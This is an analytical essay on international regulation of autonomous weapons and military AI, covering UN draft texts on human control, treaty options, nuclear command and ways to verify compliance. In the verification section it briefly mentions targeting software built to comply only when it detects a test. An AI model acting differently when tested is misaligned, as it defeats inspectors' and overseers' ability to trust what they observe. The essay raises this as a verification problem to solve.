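The limit on target type makes the largest difference. Sending the drone after radars instead of people reduces the expected number of mistakes from 120 to 0.03 over the same area and time. The December text also included a clause that limited autonomous weapons to a defined perimeter and to "military objects". Read literally, the clause would have ruled out the second mission, because a soldier is not an object. But it was only a recommendation, and the drafters may not have meant it that way.

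The number in the last row leaves out fighters who are wounded or trying to surrender, so it doesn't show that an army could hunt people safely by keeping the drone to one square kilometre for one hour. Smaller areas and shorter missions make the drone less likely to encounter such fighters, but they don't help it recognise them.

### Two standards of human control

The December version of the rolling text uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The rolling text does not use "meaningful human control". According to UNODA, the title of one side event at the September session included "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

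The two standards could lead to different answers when an army sends the radar-hunting drone over enemy territory where jamming blocks every radio link. The commander knows what the drone will attack, has fixed the area and has set a timer that destroys it after six hours, but nobody can call it back. The mission is forbidden if meaningful human control requires that a person be able to stop the attack, as campaigners commonly understand it. The December text might allow the mission. Under that text, states should ensure that an autonomous weapon "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or" has a way to destroy or disable itself, and the "and/or" means that a timer can replace the ability to recall it.

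Whether the stricter standard is better depends on where the drone flies. If medics put up tents next to the radar two hours into the mission, only a person who can still contact the drone can save them. Over a remote island with nothing on it but a radar, being able to recall the drone would protect almost nobody, and requiring it would give an advantage to an enemy with good jammers.

The flexible standard fits the facts better, but it lets each government decide what its own missions require. Russia said in September that states should choose the "specific forms and methods" of control, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting. Turkey said that references to control created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control over a weapon. A flexible standard therefore needs a fixed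 minimum, such as a rule against sending a drone into a populated area if it can't be recalled.

The standards also differ in their purpose. In the December text, human judgement and control are needed "to ensure" that a weapon's use and effects comply with the law. If software came to comply better than people do, a government could argue that less human control was appropriate. Better software would not answer Heyns's objection, which many campaigners share.

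The wording changed again in the adopted report. Both the chair and Turkey referred to "control and human judgment". In that order, "human" clearly describes "judgment" but may not describe "control". American diplomats had rejected the term "human control" in March, so the new order may be a compromise with them. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) nevertheless counts it as a success that the report says compliance with the law requires human control and judgement.

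The December text also says that a system should not be able to significantly modify its mission parameters without human involvement, including by learning during the mission. For example, if a drone sent to attack radars found none, it could not start attacking the generators that power them. Turkey accepted the corresponding paragraph of the report on the understanding that a system may still act within parameters a person has authorised, "including for self-protection and navigation". Navigation raises little concern, but self-protection could include firing at the drone's attackers as well as dropping flares.

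### Testing, training and legal review

Most of the December text's provisions on preparation use the word "should". States should test autonomous weapons with realistic simulations of their intended use, and train operators and commanders. They should also try to prevent bias in the data behind the software, and automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine even when they have reason to doubt it. In the radar example, testers would have to try the software near an airport as well as on a military range, and operators would have to practise rejecting bad suggestions.

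Lauren Barnard, who spoke for Stop Killer Robots at the March session, wanted these measures to become binding. In Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), she asked the group to delete the opening words "in addition to their legal obligations" because they imply that the measures are not legal obligations.

By July the draft had become stricter in one respect. It required that the way an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and engages targets be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Users of the radar-hunting drone would have to know how it reacts to a given signal, and it would have to react that way nearly every time. If it hit a weather station, investigators would have to be able to find out which data and people had led to the strike, and engineers would have to be able to explain why the software mistook the station for a military radar.

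Delegations disagreed about how high this standard should be. The United Arab Emirates asked about the degree of predictability and reliability required, according to a United Nations transcript. The chair said that some delegations did not regard these as agreed legal terms, while many others thought the paragraph very important. He tried to keep the paragraph by explaining the terms more fully, but they do not appear in the adopted report.

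The chair also changed the paragraph on understanding. In the December text, states were to ensure that the weapon's capabilities, limits and expected effects "are understood". The new aim is that they can be understood, because, he said, it is difficult to ensure that somebody understands them. That is true, but a commander who had not read the manual could meet the new standard if the manual was clear.

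The provision on legal review became firmer, at least in its wording. The December text said that states should review new autonomous weapons, and review them again after any change that significantly affects how they choose targets. It encouraged states to share their review methods voluntarily. On the final evening, Turkey listed the paragraph on reviews among those that used "must", then said the word applied to each state only to the extent of its existing obligations. Turkey has not joined the protocol that requires such reviews, so on its own reading the stronger word gives it no new obligation.

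### Accountability

According to the December text, people remain responsible for what they do with autonomous weapons, because responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". It says states must operate the weapons under a chain of human command, prevent and suppress violations, and have internal ways to investigate and report incidents that may have broken the laws of war. The text only recommends clear controls and written instructions.

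If the drone destroyed the weather station, the army would therefore have to investigate. It would not have to publish its findings, pay compensation or let outsiders examine the drone, so this part of the text would help most in an army that already investigates its mistakes honestly. In September the chair shortened one of the accountability paragraphs so that it would not interfere in what he called internal matters.

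### What the Red Cross and Stop Killer Robots would add

In August the ICRC called the July draft "a strong and sufficient basis" for negotiations, but it proposed two additions. The first would prohibit states from developing or using autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". This wording is close to the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty banning them. The ban would also apply to any weapon whose target profile represents people in some other way, such as by body heat or face. It would not cover drones that target tanks, even though these also kill the crews.

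The second addition would restrict the remaining autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, which rules out vehicles that are lawful targets only while soldiers use them. The ICRC says earlier versions of the rolling text had this limit, citing the December clause on "military objects". That clause was no longer in the text by July.

This second proposal would restrict armies more than it may seem. A bridge is not military by nature, and neither is a warehouse full of shells, so a weapon could not select either as a target on its own. An army could still attack them with other weapons, or with the same drone if a person selected the target. The restriction would matter little for bridges, which don't move. It would matter more for civilian trucks that the enemy has borrowed to carry ammunition, but software is also most likely to misidentify those.

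Stop Killer Robots also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, as well as any that people cannot use with meaningful human control, and to require such control over all others. Its test and the ICRC's lead to the same result in most cases, but they could differ on the radar-hunting drone that nobody can recall. The ICRC is mainly concerned with whether the commander can foresee and limit what the drone will do, which may be possible over a remote island. The campaign would probably object because nobody can intervene.

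Both proposals put substantive rules in the first tier, where the expert group's text has few. The ban on targeting people is also easier to apply than most of that text. Officers could argue at length about whether a drone's effects were adequately anticipated, but it is usually clear whether its software is designed to detect people or radars.

### What changed by September 2026

The December text opens by saying that the group had "provisionally found consensus" on its wording, although no part was final until the whole text was. States had therefore been willing, for the time being, to accept some of the language that the group later cut.

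| Provision | Earlier draft | Adopted report | Who sought the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition by capability | December | Kept | Some delegations wanted to define by purpose, but failed |
| Ban on using weapons that can't comply with the laws of war | December | Kept | – |
| Human judgement and control | December | Kept, reworded | The United States had opposed "human control" |
| Legal review | December, as "should" | Kept, as "must", within each state's existing duties | Turkey stressed the limit |
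| Making, stockpiling and transfer | December | Deleted | Unnamed delegations that rejected "shall" |
| Limit to military objects | December | Deleted by July | Not reported |
| Design and development | December | Deleted | Russia and the United States, among others |
| International law beyond the laws of war | December | Deleted | Russia and the United States, among others |
| Ethical considerations | December | Deleted | Russia and the United States, among others |
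| Predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability | July | Deleted | Russia and the United States, among others; the United Arab Emirates had questions |

Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States as two of the states that insisted on weakening the text, but doesn't say which of them asked for which cut. Austria also complained that a few delegations, which it didn't name, had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute. Two days before news came that the session's work had ended, both countries had publicly spoken well of the draft. Russia called it a step in the right direction, and the United States said that what remained was largely "a technical exercise". But the American delegate also said that the text should not present something as law if it wasn't, which may explain why words like "traceability" disappeared.

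The narrower scope could matter outside war. The General Assembly's 2025 resolution affirmed that human rights law, which governs police use of weapons at protests, applies to autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch says the report now covers only the laws of war. The chair described the control requirement a little more broadly, as serving the international law that applies in armed conflict. Neither description covers police use at a protest. States' existing human rights duties would still bind them, but a treaty based on this report would not add to them.

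The removal of rules on design and development is probably the most damaging cut. Years before a commander launches the radar-hunting drone, engineers make many of the choices that determine whether it will mistake a weather station for a target. A rule that applies only to use binds the commander, who may not be able to change those choices.

On 4 September, a day before the result was known, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to adopt the draft as it stood or a stronger one, and said that anything less would undo 12 years of progress. Three days later, it called the weaker report a sufficient foundation for negotiations. Switzerland had called the 3 September draft a "minimum substantive basis" and warned that further deletions could put the whole package at risk. The group made further deletions the next day, but no state, including Switzerland, blocked the report.

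## Could the same treaty govern other military uses of AI?

The expert group's September text leaves out Lavender, Maven and other decision-support systems, so meeting the Arusha delegation's wider request would take a much broader treaty or a second one. UN members discuss military AI as a whole in separate meetings and resolutions. The resolutions get more votes than those on autonomous weapons, probably because they don't commit anyone to a treaty.

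### The uses a weapons treaty leaves out

Software that recommends targets comes closest to an autonomous weapon, since it does everything except decide to attack. Planning tools are further removed. Some, such as programs that schedule fuel deliveries, harm nobody directly, but others may match each target with an aircraft and a bomb. If one of these recommends a 900 kg bomb where a much smaller one would do, people next door may die even though the target was correct.

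Armies also use AI for surveillance, for example to recognise faces at checkpoints or search phone records for patterns. Much of this resembles police work, and both human rights law and the laws of war limit it. Armies can later use the results to draw up target lists, so a false match at a checkpoint may lead to a mistaken strike.

In cyber operations, AI can find flaws in an enemy's computers and write code to exploit them. It is especially unclear which of these operations a treaty would cover. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, spread between computers, searched for a particular kind of industrial controller and sabotaged the Iranian centrifuges connected to it. It found its targets without further instructions, but it contained nothing anyone would now call AI. A treaty on military AI would not cover it, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would do so only if states counted code as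 a weapon.

One rule on human control could hardly fit all of these uses. Defenders of a military network want software to cut off an intruder within milliseconds, because waiting for an officer would give the intruder more time. But when software proposes a person for an airstrike, the time an officer takes to consider the proposal is the safeguard.

### A separate track at the UN

The General Assembly first addressed military AI as a separate subject in resolution 79/239, proposed by the Netherlands and South Korea and adopted on 24 December 2024. The First Committee had approved it by 165 votes to 2, with North Korea and Russia opposed and six states abstaining, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The resolution encouraged states to address the technology's opportunities and its risks, including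 arms races, miscalculation and spread to armed groups. The secretary-general then gathered views from governments, companies and researchers for a report published in 2025.

The follow-up, resolution 80/58 of December 2025, added three days of informal exchanges in Geneva. In its *UNGA 1C80* (2025) statement, the Kingdom of the Netherlands said it wanted the exchanges open to everyone who had contributed to the report. The sponsors were deliberately moving slowly, and the Dutch delegate said that some states were still developing national approaches and that the sponsors did not presume a fixed endpoint, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic record of the debate.

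Several states resisted even this. The UN Secretariat estimated that the meeting would cost about US$78,000, and Russia said the UN Disarmament Commission could hold a similar discussion at no extra cost. Russia's larger objection was that "responsible use" was a Western standard not found in the laws of war. Belarus said the key concepts lacked clear definitions. Iran thought it premature to say that existing law fully applied to AI. The United States, which had voted for the 2024 resolution, now promised to "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI".

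The United Nations reported that the committee approved the draft by 163 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, and that the full Assembly approved it by 167 votes to 5. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* lists the opponents as Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States.

Some supporters wanted more, including Egypt, which asked for stronger language on human control, and Mexico, which complained that others resisted clear references to "significant human control" (apparently an interpreter's version of "meaningful"). Human control, the central safeguard in the Arusha call, is therefore still in dispute even in the UN discussion that best matches the call's scope.

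Klare (2026) reported in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that the exchanges on 15–17 June 2026 were the first UN gathering of their kind. The United States did not attend. Many participants warned that AI speeds up decisions in combat and leaves less time for informed judgement. Their proposals ranged from a legally binding ban on AI in targeting systems to sharing information. Russia's representative opposed any binding rules. The participants largely agreed that more consultations would be useful, and UNODA was to send the First Committee a factual summary.

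On 30 October 2026, 171 states in the First Committee voted for a third resolution, which provides for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI, according to Nguyen (2026) in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*. The dialogue may be more useful than three days of informal talks, but it isn't a negotiation. Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI in the Military Domain*, thought the June meeting could grow into a single forum to replace today's patchwork of initiatives, but expected this to be difficult because the great powers are reluctant to write rules together.

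The great powers are more willing to pay for research. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) opened a centre on AI and peace in the summer of 2026, with money from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). In October it announced a forum on military AI and voluntary guidelines for companies. Russia has also sponsored a UN resolution on AI governance. The General Assembly's committee on economic matters approved it in November by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, but the text left out military uses, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported.

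### Nuclear command

AI in nuclear command can mean software that interprets signals from warning satellites, passes on orders or prepares options for a leader. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, doubted that a real attack would begin with so few and correctly reported a false alarm. A rule that only a person may order a launch would not have been enough protection, because a person could have ordered one on the basis of the false warning.

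In a separate 2025 resolution, the General Assembly demanded that "human control and oversight" be maintained over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that integrate AI, until all nuclear weapons are eliminated. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* gives the final vote as 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The First Committee had earlier approved the draft by 115 to 8, also with 44 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*.

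The nine opponents were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Six of them have nuclear weapons, though Israel doesn't acknowledge having them. Their votes are weak evidence that they want AI to launch nuclear weapons. France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised in 2022 to keep people in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control that decision. These governments are apparently more willing to make such promises themselves than to accept them as demands from states without nuclear weapons.

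That makes nuclear command a poor fit for a treaty that also covers drones and target lists. A general treaty would bind the nuclear powers only if they consented, and most of them opposed even a non-binding resolution. Nuclear command would also be hard to address under the CCW, which deals with conventional weapons.

### Voluntary commitments

Governments have also made political promises outside the UN. The best-known come from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The Netherlands hosted the first in The Hague in 2023, South Korea the second in Seoul in 2024, and Spain the third in A Coruña on 4–5 February 2026. *GC REAIM at the REAIM 2026 Summit* (2026), a report by the Dutch research institute HCSS, says the third summit was meant to turn principles into operational practice.

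About 60 states endorsed the documents from the earlier summits. ThePrint reported that only 35 of the 85 countries at the A Coruña summit signed its document at first, and that the United States and China were not among them. The document's 20 principles affirm human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encourage clear chains of command, risk assessments, testing and training. They also encourage states to share information about national oversight where security allows. The researcher Yasmin Afina said that some governments were uncomfortable with more concrete policies, even though the document was not binding. REAIM (2026) also emphasised helping countries develop their own policies and guidelines.

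The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45 endorsements, the number they had risen to by July. Ghana, Kenya, Morocco and Senegal are on the list, but South Africa is not. Its absence doesn't show that the government opposes the principles. Mexico, which is also absent, told the First Committee in 2025 that a few like-minded states should not decide for everyone else what "responsible" means. South Africa might well share that objection, because Mpapane called in Arusha for an inclusive process.

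The other main commitment is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched at the Hague summit in February 2023 and revised that November. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, but South Africa had not. Its commitments include testing military AI, having senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, and training users to recognise automation bias. The first version also called for human control over decisions on nuclear weapons, but the revision dropped this.

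Governments can agree on such promises in months, and the promises can improve practice in armies that take them seriously. But they give a foreign government or a victim's family very little to rely on. The United States reversed its policy on the UN resolutions within a year, and no treaty prevents a future administration from abandoning the declaration too.

### A target list approved in seconds

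Suppose software suggests 100 people as targets and an officer spends 20 seconds on each name before approving it. The proposals discussed so far would treat this system very differently.

| Proposal | Does it cover the system? | What the army would have to do | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert group's September text | No, because a person approves each target | Nothing | No |
| ICRC and Stop Killer Robots proposals for a treaty | No, they concern autonomous weapons | Nothing | Would be, in a treaty |
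| General Assembly resolutions on military AI | Yes | Nothing specific | No |
| A Coruña principles | Yes | Test the software, train staff, keep people responsible | No |
| Political Declaration | Yes | Train staff to resist automation bias, test, supervise | No |
| Pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill | Doubtful | Depends on whether a suggestion is part of the decision | No |
| Ban on AI in targeting systems | Yes | Stop using the software | Would be, in a treaty |
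| Existing laws of war | Yes | Do everything feasible to verify each target | Yes |

Only the existing laws of war bind the army today, and their requirement to do "everything feasible" leaves it plenty of room for argument. The pledge and the ban were among the ideas raised in Geneva in June. An army could sign the pledge and continue the practice, saying that its officer made every decision. The ban would stop the practice, but it would also stop an analyst from using software to check whether a supposed barracks is now a school.

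A more useful rule would specify what the officer has to do. Suppose ten of the 100 people are civilians, which is the error rate that Israeli officers reported for Lavender. Requiring a person to approve each strike would change nothing, because a person already does. Requiring at least two minutes per name would help only if the officer had new information to check. If the screen showed the same phone records that led to the software's errors, the officer would probably still approve strikes on the ten civilians.

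A treaty could require the army to confirm each name from a source that the software had not used, which could catch many of the ten. It could also require the army to record each check and test its officers with planted mistakes. The rule would need an exception for defence against incoming missiles, where the crew has only seconds and the target is rarely a civilian. The requirement is fairly modest, but no proposal in the table would make it binding.

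### The case for one broad treaty

A treaty that covered only autonomous weapons would encourage armies to avoid its rules by having a soldier approve each attack. Suppose one army sends out a drone that identifies trucks and attacks them by itself. The treaty would require that army to limit the area where the drone operates and to test and review its software. A second army uses the same drones and software, but a soldier presses "approve" within three seconds whenever a truck appears. The two armies would hit much the same vehicles, including the same civilian ones, but the treaty would restrict only the first.

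Targeting software can also do harm on a larger scale than a single weapon. A drone with a faulty program may kill the people near one road, while a faulty target list with thousands of names can send ordinary aircraft to bomb the wrong homes for months. A treaty that covered only the last step of an attack would therefore miss much of what worries people about AI in war.

However, a treaty could close this loophole without covering all military AI. It could define autonomous weapons so that a person's approval counts only if that person has the time, information and authority to refuse. The second army's drones would then fall under the same rules as the first army's. Outsiders would find it hard to prove how long a soldier had looked at the screen, and the states that weakened the September text would probably resist. But the change would take only one sentence and would not require a definition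 of AI.

The sentence would do less to regulate target lists for piloted aircraft. A pilot may attack a building hours after an officer approved it as a target, and calling that whole arrangement an autonomous weapon would stretch the term too far, so these lists need a separate rule.

### The case for a narrow one

Most military AI is lawful, and much of it hardly differs from the software that airlines and hospitals use to translate documents or order spare parts. Negotiators would have to exempt hundreds of such uses or write rules too general to have any effect. They would also have to define AI, which changes faster than treaties do. A definition broad enough to cover the Harpy might also cover ordinary databases.

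Covering surveillance would add a legal dispute that a narrower treaty could partly avoid. *Statement for Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), which the campaign group Privacy International made at the June exchanges, argues that human rights law already binds states throughout the life cycle of AI, in war as well as peace. India voted for the 2025 resolution but abstained on the paragraphs that mention human rights law, because it does not accept human rights obligations in armed conflict. The United States and Russia also objected to those paragraphs. Binding treaty articles on surveillance would cause far more disagreement than these short references in a non-binding resolution.

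A broad treaty would probably take longer too. Talks on autonomous weapons took more than a decade to produce a list of elements. States have discussed cyber security at the UN since 1998 and have agreed on voluntary norms and a permanent forum, but not on a treaty governing how they may use cyber operations against one another. That record offers more hope for voluntary norms on military AI than for a treaty soon. In *From Cyberspace to AI*, Lopez Conte (2026) looked to the cyber talks for lessons on cooperation, accountability and building confidence in military AI.

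Extending the treaty to other military uses of AI could lose China's conditional support. In its *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025), China's Foreign Ministry supported a binding instrument on autonomous weapons "when the conditions are mature". For military AI in general, it asked for dialogue, cooperation and better governance. The condition makes it easy for China to delay, but China has at least accepted the idea of a treaty on autonomous weapons.

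On balance, the argument for a narrow treaty is stronger, provided the treaty still addresses sham approvals. The Minab school strike supports this view. If an old record put the school on the target list, a treaty on AI might not have applied at all, whereas a rule on checking targets would apply whether the entry came from software or from a clerk. Lavender and Minab both involved poor verification, and negotiators could write a rule about that without regulating every computer in an army.

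### A framework with later protocols

As a middle course, states could adopt a framework treaty with a few general duties and add protocols on particular uses as they agree on them. The framework might cover any software that contributes directly to an attack, and require armies to test it, keep records and make a named officer responsible for it. A first protocol could deal with autonomous weapons and a second with target recommendations. Later protocols could cover planning tools and cyber operations. The treaty would not cover software for managing spare parts or translating.

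This would suit a subject that already appears on the agendas of many bodies, as Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin noted in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*. It would also let South Africa pursue the whole Arusha request without delaying the part closest to agreement.

Framework treaties have a mixed record. States agreed a framework convention on the ozone layer in 1985 and a protocol with binding cuts just two years later. Clear science and the prospect of substitutes for the harmful chemicals helped. The 1992 climate convention led to the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which the United States never ratified. A government can join a framework, take credit for it and stay out of every protocol that would change its behaviour. The CCW limits this by requiring each new member to accept at least two protocols, though a state may choose the two that restrict it least.

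The CCW is a framework treaty, so states could add a protocol on autonomous weapons to it. Targeting software would be harder to include, because many states would say that a program that only suggests targets is not a weapon. A framework covering both would probably need a new treaty. Negotiators might then spend years on its general principles, delaying the rules on autonomous weapons. They could avoid that delay by adopting the framework and its first protocol together, as states did in 1980 with the CCW and its first three protocols.

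## Could anyone check that states comply?

Suppose an inspector finds two attack drones in a hangar with the same airframe, camera, radio and computer. Only their software differs. One shows its operator a picture of a truck and waits for approval before attacking, while the other attacks the truck by itself. An inspector allowed to read the code might tell them apart, but a technician could later copy the second drone's program onto the first within minutes. The German physicist Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, therefore considers it virtually impossible to confirm in advance that a drone can't attack autonomously. The change may not even require new code. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, points out that autonomy might be just a setting on a drone that people normally operate remotely.

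Nuclear arms control relied on counting things that are hard to alter. The New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, according to *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024). The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same, so experts built a detector that let inspectors distinguish them by the neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) recount this case in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* and say that AI has no equivalent measurement.

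Counting autonomous weapons therefore wouldn't show whether a state is complying. If a treaty allowed each army 1,000 of them, an army that also had 50,000 remotely piloted drones could pass an inspection, then convert the drones and have 51,000 autonomous weapons within a week.

### Reviews and sample tests

The least intrusive method would be for states to share their weapons reviews. An inspector would receive a document describing what the weapon is for, how the army tested it and where commanders may not use it. This would prove that lawyers had examined one version of the software, but a state could cheat by reviewing a cautious version and installing another. Even an honest state would probably remove the performance figures, because an enemy could use them to design decoys.

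States could start sharing reviews without a treaty. UNIDIR's *Verification Without a Treaty* suggests that a state can take steps on its own to prove it is keeping a promise, such as a promise to halt nuclear tests. But other countries can detect a nuclear explosion with their own instruments, whereas they would have to take much of a drone review on trust.

Inspectors could also pick a few drones from an army's stock, fly them over dummy trucks and use the test results to see whether each one waited for approval. That would be good evidence about those drones on that day, but the army could load different software afterwards. It could also write software that complies only when it detects a test, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars. The inspected state might also tamper with the inspectors' equipment, a problem that *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* describes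 as unsolved even in nuclear arms control. Stop Killer Robots doubts that anyone could reliably test the more complex systems.

Inspectors would learn more if they had access to the code, training data and logs. Fujimoto and Benz want states to agree on which of these they could share while protecting their secrets. Armies have good reason to resist, since an enemy who knew how a drone recognises a truck would know how to fool it.

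### A sealed record of each strike

In 2013 Altmann and Mark Gubrud proposed checking after each attack whether a person had controlled it. If an operator approved a strike on a truck, for example, the control station would record the video on the screen, the commands, the operator's hands on the controls, and the names of the operator and the commander. The drone would separately record when it fired, and the army would keep both records.

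Software would then turn each record into a short code, called a hash. Changing even one bit of the record would produce a different code, and nobody could reconstruct the record from the code. The station would immediately send its code to the drone, and finding it there would be evidence that the two had been in contact during the attack.

An international inspectorate would collect the codes regularly. Months later, when the records no longer mattered to the fighting, it would ask for the originals from some attacks and check that they produced the same codes. It could choose attacks at random or because something looked suspicious. The army would have handed over the codes before it knew which attacks it would have to explain, so the inspectorate could learn a lot from a modest sample. If 1% of the recorded attacks had no operator, an inspectorate that checked 300 at random would have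 about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

Matching codes would prove that nobody had changed a record since the attack, but not that the record was true. An army could stage the video, or have a soldier approve everything the software suggested. The times in the record might expose a soldier who approved every strike within three seconds. The easiest way to cheat would be to leave the recorder off some drones and never report their attacks. To detect this, inspectors would need a wreck, a witness or footage from a strike for which they had no code. Altmann acknowledges that cheating still needs systematic study.

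He expects the cost to be negligible compared with the weapons' cost, which is more plausible for a Reaper drone than for a $300 Molniya. Cheap attack drones also destroy themselves on impact, so they would have to send their data to the control station before they hit, over the same link that enemy forces try to jam.

The scheme was designed for a rule that a person must control every attack. Some autonomous attacks would be lawful under the expert group's text, so the records would also need to include the limits the commander had set. In September, delegations removed a traceability requirement that would have given inspectors a reason to ask for such records.

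### Wrecks and components

Investigators don't always need the attacker's help to find evidence that a weapon was autonomous. They may recover flight logs, images, code and traceable parts from a wreck. Kallenborn considers a drone's inability to receive remote commands strong evidence of autonomy, and the lack of a specialised AI chip strong evidence against it. But the lack of a chip would mislead investigators about a weapon like the Harpy, which can hunt radars without one. Behaviour can also suggest autonomy, for example when a weapon reacts too fast for a person to be controlling it, or when hundreds of drones adapt together to unexpected events.

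An army can frustrate this work by encrypting the software or making the drone destroy itself. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), attribution is also likely to become harder when drones work with little or no data link. A former employee of the nuclear test-ban organisation warned that AI-guided weapons leave no forensic signature, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre. The drone that hit Zaporizhzhia in July shows that this is too pessimistic, because it left a computer with readable code. But Russia could encrypt the code in its next drone, and an investigation of this kind starts only after a weapon has been used, when people may already have died.

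Controls on exports and components would give inspectors sales records and perhaps a register of chips. These would prove where a part went, but not what software it runs. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) explains that governments have concentrated on hardware because software spreads easily and evades monitoring. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes registering advanced AI chips and inspecting randomly chosen owners. This could work for data centres, which keep thousands of chips in one building. It would work much less well for drones, which can use small computers that anyone can buy from a reseller. Smuggling is also a problem. According to the same paper, widespread smuggling replaced legal workarounds after the United States tightened its chip rules in October 2023.

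Sealed records and wreck investigations are the most promising of these methods. They work best together, because an army would find it hard to explain a wreck with no matching record.

### Chemical weapons, landmines and blinding lasers

The 1993 treaty banning chemical weapons has the strongest inspection system of the three. Its members declare their stocks and relevant factories, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit them. The inspectors confirmed the destruction of the last declared stockpile in 2023. Altmann would model an inspectorate for autonomous weapons on that organisation. Its record supports him because it shows that governments and private companies will admit inspectors for a ban they value.

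Even the Chemical Weapons Convention has gaps. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of another, but none had taken place by 2021, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). Syria joined in 2013 and later used sarin again. Destruction is also harder to verify for software than for chemical weapons. After inspectors watch a state burn its nerve agent, it needs a factory to make more, but a state that deletes a targeting program in front of them may have kept a copy.

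The 1997 landmine ban has no permanent inspection body. Members must destroy their stockpiles within four years and report every year on what they have destroyed, what they still hold and where mines remain in the ground. Campaigners compare these reports with evidence from the field. Members have destroyed more than 55 million mines, so public reports and outside researchers can evidently do a lot without inspectors. Reporting would work less well for autonomous weapons, because a state could truthfully report a drone as remotely piloted and make it autonomous the next day.

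Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recently announced that they were leaving the landmine ban, and Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty. All six cited security concerns, according to SIPRI's *Towards Multilateral Policy on AWS* (2025). Better inspections would not have kept them in, because the treaty's recent trouble came from these open decisions, not from secret cheating.

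The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers provides for even less checking. It has no inspectors, but it requires members to take precautions, including training, so that soldiers don't blind people with other lasers. The United States cancelled a blinding laser weapon in 1995, and no army has openly made such weapons a regular part of its arsenal since. Legal equipment such as laser rangefinders can also damage eyes, so the protocol's record is the best evidence that a ban can hold when legal and illegal devices differ mainly in design.

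However, armies lost little by giving up blinding lasers, since they had plenty of other ways to stop an enemy soldier. A drone that can find targets despite jamming is much more useful to them. Doctors can also recognise laser burns on a retina, whereas a truck hit by an autonomous weapon looks much like one hit by a piloted drone.

### Would a ban bind only the honest?

Critics argue that honest states would give up a useful weapon while others secretly kept it, and that fear of this would tempt the honest ones to cheat too. An American commission on AI and national security concluded that arms control for AI-enabled weapons was "currently technically unverifiable", as Altmann notes, though it also recommended research into verification. Fujimoto and Benz support arms control but concede that it may bring little security without credible verification. They point to the 1972 ban on biological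 weapons, which has no formal verification system. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran a huge secret weapons programme.

Supporters reply that many laws of war work without inspectors. An army that accepts a ban writes it into its manuals and teaches it to its officers. It also stops ordering the weapon, so companies have less reason to develop it. An officer who wanted to break the ban would need help from technicians and lawyers, any of whom might object or talk to a journalist, as the six Israeli officers did about Lavender. This works much better in countries where people can speak up than in Russia.

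Treaties without inspectors are common. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight at all. This doesn't show that those agreements worked, and Wan and colleagues call them fragile. They also found that states concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s, so the wait for a fully verified treaty could be very long. Wan and colleagues say that, because of the ban on cluster munitions, using them now damages a country's reputation. Russia and Ukraine, which never joined the ban, have used them anyway.

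How much cheating matters depends on what the cheat would gain. A state that secretly kept 50 nuclear missiles could threaten the survival of a neighbour that had given up its own. Secretly keeping autonomous targeting software would give a state an advantage at the start of a war, but its opponent could capture the drones, learn what they do and install similar software in its own drones. Software is easy to change, which makes the ban hard to verify but also limits the risk to states that obey it. For the same reason, the ban could collapse quickly once one side broke it.

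The critics' argument is stronger against a ban on possessing autonomous weapons than against rules on how armies use them. A state that keeps these weapons off busy roads protects civilians there whether or not its enemy does the same. A violation also leaves victims and wreckage that investigators can examine.

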